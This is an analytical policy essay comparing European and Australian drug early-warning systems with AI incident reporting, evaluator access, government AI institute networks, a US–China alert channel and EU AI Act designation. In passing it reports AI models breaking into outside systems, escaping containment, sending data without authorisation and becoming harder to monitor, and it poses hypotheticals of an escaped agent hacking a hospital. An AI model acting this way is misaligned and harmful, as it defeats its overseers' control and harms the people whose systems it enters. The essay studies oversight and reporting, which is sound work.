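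Analysts can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. A similar ratio could help with AI incidents, because simple counts can't distinguish a more dangerous product from a more popular one. If unauthorised actions made up 4 per cent of the reports about one model and 1 per cent of those about its rivals, the difference would deserve attention even without user numbers. But companies would have to report by the same rules, because otherwise a developer that searched its logs unusually hard for unauthorised actions would look worse.

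Medicine monitoring also has serious failures. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Drug companies may also hide what they know. The French company Servier sold Mediator, a diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss, from 1976 until 2009. Servier's duty to report did not protect patients. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, could see the harm without relying on the company, and she helped expose the drug's link to heart-valve damage. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter.

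For the leading AI developers, these rules are a better starting point than illicit-drug monitoring because a regulator knows whom to ask, and the clinical-trial rule addresses the problem of unreleased models. Developers could in some ways do better than drug companies, which rarely observe patients, because developers can keep detailed records of what their models do on their own servers.

The comparison with medicines regulation is weaker in other respects. Most AI developers don't need a licence, so a regulator can't withdraw one as it could for a medicine. Patients have a reason to report unwanted side effects, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack will keep quiet about what it can do. Illicit drug monitoring is a closer comparison for open-weight models, because the developer has no logs to search when the model runs on someone else's computer, and the main sources are police,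 victims and outside researchers.

The most important gap concerns frontier companies' internal tests. There is usually no equivalent of Irène Frachon here, because no outside professional routinely sees the results. Some companies have begun to give outsiders access.

### Letting outside evaluators in

OpenAI brought in METR after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to working with METR on an independent review of the break-ins by its models, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office. GovAI found that voluntary investigations of this kind had produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

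Investigating incidents won't reveal a dangerous capability that has not yet caused one. For example, a government would want to know early about an AI system that speeds up the development of its successors. Such a system might have no victim to report it, and the ability alone would not count as an incident under the EU's or the states' definitions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. Arnold and Llerena add that companies will often use their most capable models internally first, so governments could fall further behind companies in what they know.

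Regular access would suit such capabilities better than an investigation after the fact. Ziosi describes the logic of SB 53 as "trust but verify": companies hold much of the expertise and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it. The public checking is less developed, and Ziosi thinks California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Outside evaluators may also see trade secrets, and Arnold and Llerena want disclosure laws to include clear rules on confidentiality. But if a company removes the evidence behind a finding from the public report, readers have to trust the evaluator. A government AI institute could receive the full report in confidence, which would protect the company's secrets and let someone besides the evaluator review the evidence.

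These arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. METR is one of very few organisations with the skills and access for this work, and it has worked with two competing companies. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report. Bank examiners face this problem less because the law gives them access.

The federal government is pushing more companies in this direction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). How much the audits add will depend on whether the auditors can see internal models and test records, and on who receives their findings.

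### What a candid report can cost

A detailed account of an incident helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case against the company that reported it. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may reveal what failed, which safeguards fell short, and what engineers knew at the time.

A company that cared only about its own costs would disclose an incident when:

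D < q × H

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, and it would cost $50 million if outsiders found out first. Staying silent then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. After Hugging Face went public, OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role secret. A tip in a police spam folder was much less likely to be discovered. On this reasoning, voluntary disclosure is least reliable for incidents that nobody else can see.

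Anthropic's October report is evidence against such a cynical view, because the company disclosed the tip when it could probably have kept quiet. But it had signed the White House accord ten days earlier and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes concealment riskier. OpenAI has also published more than the law clearly required. In September it introduced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But companies can withdraw a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive.

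Voluntary disclosure could soon become expensive. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. State officials had earlier said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and the state had good reason to seek compensation or safer practices. Even so, other developers might see only that a company can be sued over an incident it had no duty to report to the state. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

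Federal policy gives AI companies conflicting incentives. The Super Intelligence Force has reportedly urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge AI companies' compliance programmes. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Better monitoring gives prosecutors a reason to be lenient, but it also creates more records that they can examine.

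GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, rules that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. It would combine these with mandatory reporting of near misses, coverage of training and internal use, and independent investigation of the most serious cases. American aviation has had a limited safe harbour since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names before it shares the reports.

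The same limits would suit AI. A developer that promptly reported a near miss could avoid a regulatory fine for it, but people harmed by its model could still sue. To qualify for the protection, developers should also have to search their test records regularly. Otherwise a company could learn of its near misses as late as Anthropic learned of the police tip and still qualify, because the time it took to report would be counted only from when it looked.

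## National drug networks and government AI institutes

When a developer or an outside evaluator reports a dangerous capability to one government, other governments may not hear about it. The European drug system avoids this problem by passing a finding from one laboratory to 29 countries. The closest AI counterpart is a network of ten government AI institutes, including the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, but it works quite differently.

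### How 29 countries report as one system

Each country in the European system has a national focal point, an office that collects domestic reports and sends them to the agency in Lisbon. Countries organise their own systems but all use a common reporting format, guidelines and tools, according to the EMCDDA. They report important events as they happen and send yearly totals for seizures and poisonings.

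In their 2007 guidelines, EMCDDA and Europol recommended that focal points keep in regular contact with police liaison units, forensic and toxicology laboratories, and the government departments that enact drug controls. A focal point therefore knows both the people who find a drug and the people who can ban it. EUDA's *Reitox Alliance operating framework* (2025) sets out how the agency and the focal points work together, and provides for assessing the focal points and developing their skills.

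EU law requires countries to report discoveries, so a focal point doesn't have to decide whether sharing one is in its country's interest. The reports go into a shared database, the European Database on New Drugs. Shared names matter too, because laboratories that use different names for a molecule may not realise they have found the same one. The agency has a naming framework for synthetic cannabinoids, listed in the bibliography at drugsandalcohol.ie, an Irish research library.

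Laboratories also need to know whether their results are right. COPOLAD's *Early Warning System on NPS and Emerging Drug Phenomena* (2022), a manual from a drug policy programme linking Europe and Latin America, refers to an international programme of collaborative exercises. The UN's drugs office sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, so that each laboratory can check whether it identified them correctly.

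A network can detect far more than its individual members. Suppose each of 29 national systems has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a new opioid in its first month on sale, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

The real gain is smaller, because a new drug may reach only a few countries at first and laboratories tend to miss the same drugs. The calculation also assumes that whoever notices the drug tells everyone else. In Europe the law supports this, but some networks have to rely on goodwill.

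### Trust in Australia's warning network

Australia's six states and two main territories mostly run their own health services. *Co-design of the Australian Prompt Response Network* reports that these fragmented services shared too little information, which made drug information and education inconsistent. The National Centre for Clinical Research on Emerging Drugs (NCCRED) responded by setting up a national network for sharing warnings. According to NCCRED, the network has an online community, regular meetings and a National Signal Register, which shows incidents reported by health, toxicology and police agencies without identifying the people involved.

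Freestone, Barratt and colleagues, in *Identifying concerns and collaborating for rapid response*, interviewed 20 people who had worked with the network, for about 90 minutes each. The network had 88 member organisations. Interviewees thought it had improved relationships between them and helped public alerts go out faster and reach more people. They also described three obstacles:

- Health services, police, researchers and drug users' organisations sometimes had competing priorities.
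- There were no agreed rules for sharing data between states.
- Early warning work had little money.

NCCRED funded this evaluation and several of its authors work there, which is a reason for some caution about the praise. The complaints are more convincing because neither the interviewees nor the researchers had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

The conflict with police priorities can discourage people from providing information. Drug-checking services test drugs that people bring in voluntarily, and RMIT's *New study on drug checking* reports concern that police might use the results in ways that damage trust in the service. People who expect the police to visit them will stop bringing samples. An AI developer might likewise share less information with a government institute if it expects that information to be used in a lawsuit.

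Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects Australian drug users. Only a few companies train frontier models, so even a short description of an unusual capability could reveal whose model it was.

### Ten members and three joint tests

The AI institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government announced the new name and the UK's role as network coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

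The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's purpose as advancing the science of AI evaluation. That purpose is narrower than early warning, which also requires someone to pass on urgent findings.

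Members have run three joint tests:

| Date | Models | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Academic knowledge, mistakes about a supplied text, and performance in several languages | Small differences in method could change the results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, using over 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Safeguards varied between languages, and AI graders were not always reliable |
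| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | Whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and how well they could hack | The exercise was mainly about how to test agents, not how the models scored |

The reports on the second and third tests list nine members as participants, all but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The tests resemble the collaborative exercises for drug laboratories. In those exercises, the UN's drugs office knows what is in each sample, so it can tell a laboratory that its answer is wrong. But when two AI institutes get different scores, nobody has a correct answer to compare them with, so the institutes can only look for the difference in method that caused the disagreement.

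The network's members had just completed their first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance, which is mainly for outside evaluators, covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, improve elicitation and keep useful logs. After the meeting, the members planned further guidance, with particular attention to AI agents.

### What each network can require

| | European drug network | AI institutes' network |
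|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | EU law requires countries to report new substances | The network's 2026 statements mention no duty to report findings to other members |
| Common measurement | Laboratories identify the molecule and can check their methods on known samples | Members have shared guidance, but scores still depend on the test conditions |
| Access to samples | Police and customs can seize them | Anyone can download an open-weight model, but developers control access to unreleased ones |
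| Confidentiality | Countries share technical details within the network, and the agency controls publication | Members discuss what to withhold from the public; the 2026 statements give no rules for sharing findings on unreleased models |
| Link to a decision-maker | The agency's assessment goes to the European Commission, which can ban a drug | Each institute advises its own government, and the network has no regulatory powers |

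Common measurement is technically the hardest of these problems, but the AI network has done most of its work on it. The other four depend more on political decisions. Governments could agree to notify each other of serious findings even while their tests are imperfect, just as European countries report new drugs before anyone knows how harmful they are.

The AI network's discussion of confidentiality has mostly been about what to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details such as test questions about weapons or methods for getting around safeguards. This helps an evaluator decide what to make public, but doesn't settle whether the UK, for example, may send the withheld details to Japan.

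The link to a decision-maker is weak for a different reason. The EMCDDA was responsible for both warning and assessment, but no central body does either for the AI network. Anyone with a finding that concerns all ten members would have to persuade ten sets of officials separately.

### If the UK found a dangerous ability in a US model

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased model from an American company and finds that the model can take control of water-treatment plants without human help. AISI has the model only because the company provided it. AISI would normally tell the company first, since the company can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release.

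AISI is part of the British government, so it could also warn ministers and the country's cybersecurity agency, subject to any confidentiality terms it had accepted. Ministers and the agency could help water companies prepare, but they would have much less power over the model, because the UK does not license frontier models and this one would be on computers in the United States.

The US government has more power over the company, as it showed in June 2026 when it forced the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, so CAISI would be the most useful foreign body to tell. The two institutes already worked together in 2024, when they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but both companies had agreed to those tests. If this developer had given access only to AISI, it might object to AISI passing on the details. British officials might decide that the danger justified telling Washington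 anyway, but they would risk losing access to the company's next model.

The other eight members could easily remain unaware of the danger. AISI could tell them if its agreement with the developer allowed it, but network membership does not appear to require this. The EU might learn something from the developer's risk report if the developer has signed the code of practice. Japan or Kenya might learn of the danger only from a public report.

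If a hospital laboratory in France finds a new opioid in a patient's blood, it tells the French focal point, which has to report the drug to the agency. If the agency confirms that the drug is new, it sends the chemical data to all 29 countries. A laboratory in Warsaw can then search its own samples for the same drug. Nobody needs the manufacturer's permission at any stage, and the manufacturer can't take the blood sample back.

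Involving the company early is useful because it can fix its model, but the company may also influence who else is told. Access agreements could address this in advance by specifying which foreign institutes AISI may tell and what kinds of results would allow it to tell them. Otherwise, officials would have to negotiate permission after finding the danger, when the company has the most to lose.

### The US–China incident channel

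China produces the best open-weight models, so its absence from the network leaves a large gap. The United States has tried to fill part of that gap through direct talks. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

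Within a week, the American and Chinese governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as referring to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese text as referring to "AI incidents". The governments also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November.

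According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent said the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as cyberattacks and biological threats from non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

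A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. The two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically.

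Even a simple channel could be useful in an emergency. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick message could make clear that this was an accident and help the hospital stop the agent. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

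A channel for incidents would provide little early warning of new capabilities. If a model showed in a secure test that it could hack into hospitals, there might be no incident to report. The drug network also gets constant practice. It identified 47 new substances in 2024, almost one a week, according to EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System monitors 1000 NPS*. A line reserved for emergencies might go unused for years, and officials could discover its faults only when they needed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore urge the two capitals to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

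### Would rivals share a warning?

There are good reasons to doubt that governments would share such warnings with rivals. A government that warns a rival about a new hacking ability also reveals that the ability is possible and that one of its own companies has it. Its spies may want to use the ability, or to fix weaknesses at home before anyone else learns of them. It also can't be sure that the rival will share warnings in return.

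Sharing has already become harder in public health, where the common interest seems clearer. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) argues that strategic rivalry now determines who shares genetic data on dangerous pathogens, and on what terms. According to *Defences against Disease X weakened by one missing ingredient* (2026), many countries doubt that they would receive vaccines and treatments in return for their data.

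AI is at least as competitive. The US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. National interests matter even among the ten members of the institutes' network. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

But rivals do cooperate on narrow technical dangers when withholding information would hurt both sides. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments drew up a treaty that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it. More recently, at the September summit where the AI channel was announced, the White House welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The two countries also agreed to strengthen crisis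 communications between their armed forces.

Bessent argued that China has its own reasons to worry about AI, citing a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent was promoting an agreement, so he had an interest in making China seem receptive. Still, an uncontrolled AI agent or a terrorist with a powerful open-weight model could threaten both countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that would not reveal sensitive details.

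These precedents support some kinds of AI warning better than others. The nuclear treaty requires countries to report reactor accidents but makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agent that escapes across a border resembles a reactor accident, and its developer's government may gain by admitting it quickly. A hacking ability in an unreleased model is closer to a weapon, and governments have much stronger reasons to keep it secret. An early warning would, however, give other countries time to repair their systems before an attacker obtained the model or one like it.

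## Expert assessment and designation of AI models

The network of AI institutes has no body that can act on a warning for all its members, but the European Union has created one for its own market. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can class a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model, which places stricter duties on its developer. A panel of scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert. This arrangement is the closest existing counterpart to the drug sequence of detecting, assessing and listing, so it is the best available test of premise 4, that experts can judge a hazard on limited evidence within a set time.

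### A presumption based on computing power

The strictest class is mainly for models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

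training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the AI institutes jointly tested in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

*Article 52*, the European Commission's online edition of the procedure as it stood in July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. A company training a model on 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. If it planned to train for several months, it would know well in advance that it would cross the threshold. Its notice should therefore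 reach the Commission before the model has any abilities to test, whereas a drug laboratory can't report anything until it has a sample.

The disadvantage is that computing power is a very poor indicator of what a model can do. The newest models from the leading developers almost certainly exceed the threshold, so it can't separate a model that can break into a hospital's network from one that can't. The drug agency's most useful work is choosing the about 4 per cent of monitored substances that deserve a full assessment, and the presumption provides no way to make that choice among frontier models.

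The Commission knows that computing power is a stand-in for capabilities. In October 2025 it published six research reports, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities more directly and studies of safety tests and of how many people a model reaches (European Commission, 2025).

### Rebuttal, designation and reassessment

A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the arguments aren't "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the strictest class, so the developer has the burden of proof. With isotonitazene, by contrast, the scientists had to find severe risks before the Commission could list the drug. Poor evidence therefore tends to leave a drug legal but keep a large AI model under the stricter rules.

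The Commission can also designate models itself, including those below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the criteria include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, how independently the model can act and which tools it can use. The Commission can change these criteria through a delegated act, the same instrument it uses to add a drug to the EU list, although the act for a drug names a specific substance rather than changing the criteria for later decisions.

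Designation requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban the model. A mistaken designation therefore does much less harm than a mistaken drug listing, so designating on weaker evidence is reasonable.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so by the time a company gets a designation lifted, few of its customers may still use the model.

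Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for publishing the first list.

| Step | EU drug procedure | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A laboratory identifies a substance | A developer calculates that training will cross the threshold, or the Commission or its panel suspects a risk |
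| Notice | National report "without undue delay" | Developer's notice within two weeks |
| Burden of proof | Scientists must find severe risks | Above the threshold, the developer must show that its model is an exception |
| Call for action | The agency, the Commission or a majority of member states asks for an initial report | A majority of the scientific panel votes for a qualified alert |
| Expert assessment | Six weeks, which the Commission may extend | The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert; Articles 52 and 90 set no deadline for evaluating the model |
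| Listing | A delegated act adds the substance to an annex | The model enters the class by presumption or designation, and the Commission publishes a list |
| Effect | Member states must criminalise trafficking | The developer takes on further safety duties |
| Reassessment | No fixed point in the procedure | On the developer's request, six months after designation at the earliest |

Most of the AI column depends on a number or a company's notice. Expert judgement enters mainly through the alert.

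### What it takes to issue an alert

The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

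On paper this is a low bar, because the panel could send an alert about a model before any test result or injury. The first ground also covers models already in the strictest class, so an alert on that ground is the only step in the procedure that could respond to a sudden jump in one ability.

The voting rules make an alert harder to issue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members, or 31 votes on a full panel of 60. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If they need information from the company, the rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, must first get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to process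 the request and may refuse it.

Even when it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see what the company sends. So at least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the confidential evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets and the details of dangerous abilities, but it also prevents most of the panel from examining and debating the whole file, as the drug committee does.

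Once a complete alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it or close it. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel answers. If the company takes four weeks to reply to the original request and the panel then votes at once, the request, the reply and the processing of the alert would take eight weeks in total. By then the AI Office would only have decided whether to act, whereas the drug committee normally has to finish its assessment in six weeks.

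The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint members of the panel to do so, and require the developer to make changes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups describe measures that escalate from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

A qualified alert has a narrower audience than an alert from the drug agency. It goes to the AI Office, which must inform the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before using its powers. The alert procedure does not send it to hospitals, power companies or software makers, which may need to protect themselves while the regulator decides what to do about the developer.

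### Sixty experts and no known alert

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. Applications to join the panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the 60 experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). There was therefore no panel to issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months, during which Anthropic announced Mythos.

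Most of the members work at universities. The European Commission's page on the panel lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a member. Members cannot work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence. This rule is sensible, but it excludes some of the people who have tested frontier models most closely.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that escape their developers' control, whether people can still monitor how models reason, and AI that improves its own successors. Panel members then contributed questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and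 what they had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is closer to early warning because it concerns a change in the technology and not just past events.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the wider set of requests, which covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Much of the agenda at the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, was about deciding what to work on, from cyber risk to biological weapons and loss of control.

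None of the Commission's accounts of these meetings mentions a qualified alert or a published list of systemic-risk models. Nor does *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026), which covers the 18 November meeting where the panel's chair spoke. One secondary account dates a first list to May 2026, but the Commission's pages on the procedure and the panel don't confirm it. A published list would be harder to miss than an alert, which could be issued without public notice because the regulation's publication requirement covers the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention alerts.

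The AI Office therefore seems to have used its own powers, after events that were already public. It still hadn't finished on 6 December, 18 weeks after it gained those powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By comparison, the risk assessment of isotonitazene was finished 14 weeks after the drug agency's review meeting.

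The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office, which was using new powers for the first time and faces a dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that enforcement has also drawn criticism within the EU for its pace and resources. So far, premise 4 is supported by a legal procedure but no completed case.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

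Unlike the drug procedure, the EU's code of practice requires forecasts. Developers that sign it must divide each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The developer must explain its assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is, and may draw on forecasts made with other companies.

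The AI Office could ask developers which capabilities they expect their models to gain, whereas a drug agency can't ask an illegal laboratory which opioid it plans to make next year. A developer knows what it is training, how much computing power it has bought and how its unfinished models are performing. If it told the office that it expected to reach a higher tier of hacking ability in the spring, the office could spend the winter preparing tests and finding people to run them. That would shorten the months before and after the expert assessment, which were the longest part of the drug procedure for isotonitazene.

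The forecasts would be more useful if somebody checked them afterwards. One standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If a developer gave a 20 per cent chance of reaching a new tier within six months and then reached it, the score would be 0.64. A forecast of 70 per cent would have scored 0.09. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a company that repeatedly gave low probabilities before reaching higher tiers would either be forecasting poorly or have a reason to keep its forecasts low. A high forecast may attract regulators' attention and reveal plans to competitors.

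Developers also define the tiers themselves. OpenAI already places its two Astra models in the highest cybersecurity category on its own scale, which leaves no higher category to forecast. The code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model is in the top tier has to add another. But the code is voluntary, and the company decides where the new tier begins.

The civil society letter raises a related concern, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify figures such as computing power and test results. Otherwise, a company could understate both its current position and how soon it expects that position to change.

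### Testing before release in the United States

The US counterpart is the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in 2026. It set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models and includes a clause against interpreting it as a licensing regime. In practice, the government has strongly influenced releases. OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House, and officials used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market in June.

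In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that the standards are opaque. Nobody outside the process knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic said it had tested its model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The later restriction rested on verbal evidence, without a report of an expert-led evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have it lifted. Londoño argues that this could be worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal regulator has to give public reasons and allow appeals.

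Cato opposes pre-approval of AI in general, but the complaint about opacity doesn't depend on that view. A company can't prepare for a test whose standard is unknown, and outside scientists can't tell whether officials applied it correctly. The usual objection, that published tests can help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, is a good reason to keep the tasks secret but not to hide the criteria. The drug agency publishes the five criteria it uses at review meetings without helping anyone make a drug.

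Londoño goes further, claiming that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June episode only weakly supports this claim, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with the testing. That cooperation did not protect it from a later restriction.

The essay also favors basing decisions on specific risks rather than on broad concerns about a model's capacity or computing power. That argument also applies to the EU, which publishes its threshold and procedure but uses a threshold that does not measure any specific danger. The US government did respond to a specific danger, but it did not publish how it had assessed that danger.

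### Judging a danger before anyone is hurt

The isotonitazene committee inferred the drug's likely dangers from its well-studied relatives. An AI panel would need a chain of inference of its own.

In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network with its safeguards off. This result could be a starting point for establishing a concrete risk at EU level, but the panel would also have to judge whether attackers could get around the safeguards or steal the model, whether real European networks resemble the simulated one, and whether defenders would stop the attack in time. The panel could not determine any of this from the test, but experts on networks and criminal groups could give reasonable estimates for all of it, as toxicologists did for a drug they had barely seen.

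How strong the chain needs to be depends on what officials intend to do. An action is worth taking, compared with doing nothing, when:

p × e × H > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm if nobody acts, e is the share of that harm the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose an attack would cause €10 billion of damage. The other figures are also invented:

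| | Warning to defenders | Withdrawal of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | €20 million | €4 billion |
| Share of harm prevented | 20% | 80% |
| Lowest probability that justifies it | 1% | 50% |

A panel that is 10 per cent sure a model is dangerous should warn people but shouldn't withdraw the model. If it had to meet the standard for withdrawal before warning anyone, it would stay silent in many cases where a warning was worthwhile. The AI Act's "reason to suspect" standard suits a warning, although alerts under the Act go to a regulator that must then decide on stronger measures.

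Tests miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones, and when dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous versions and 49 harmless ones, so 27 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On the figures above, a 27 per cent chance of danger is still more than enough to justify a warning.

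A second test of the same quality, applied to the flagged versions, would raise the share to about 87 per cent, enough for a withdrawal. But the number of dangerous versions missed would rise from two to about four. The calculation also assumes that the two tests fail independently. If two teams use the same weak prompts, they will tend to miss the same abilities, and the second test will add little.

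The two errors harm different people. A false alarm hurts the developer and its customers, who know what they have lost and can complain at once. Londoño notes that the June shutdown disrupted businesses around the world. Repeated false alarms may also lead defenders to ignore the panel. A miss hurts people such as patients at a hospital that attackers later shut down, who don't know in advance that they will be victims and have nobody lobbying for them. Officials who hear mainly from developers and their customers may wait for more proof than the danger justifies, though after one serious attack they may act on too little.

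It can be hard to tell afterwards which error occurred. If defenders repair their systems after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look unnecessary even if the repairs prevented an attack. Anthropic's Fable returned to the market with tighter safeguards after the June restriction. The company could have fixed a real danger, or a false alarm could have ended in a negotiated compromise. The government published no assessment that would let anyone tell which happened.

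## What a list of dangerous AI would name

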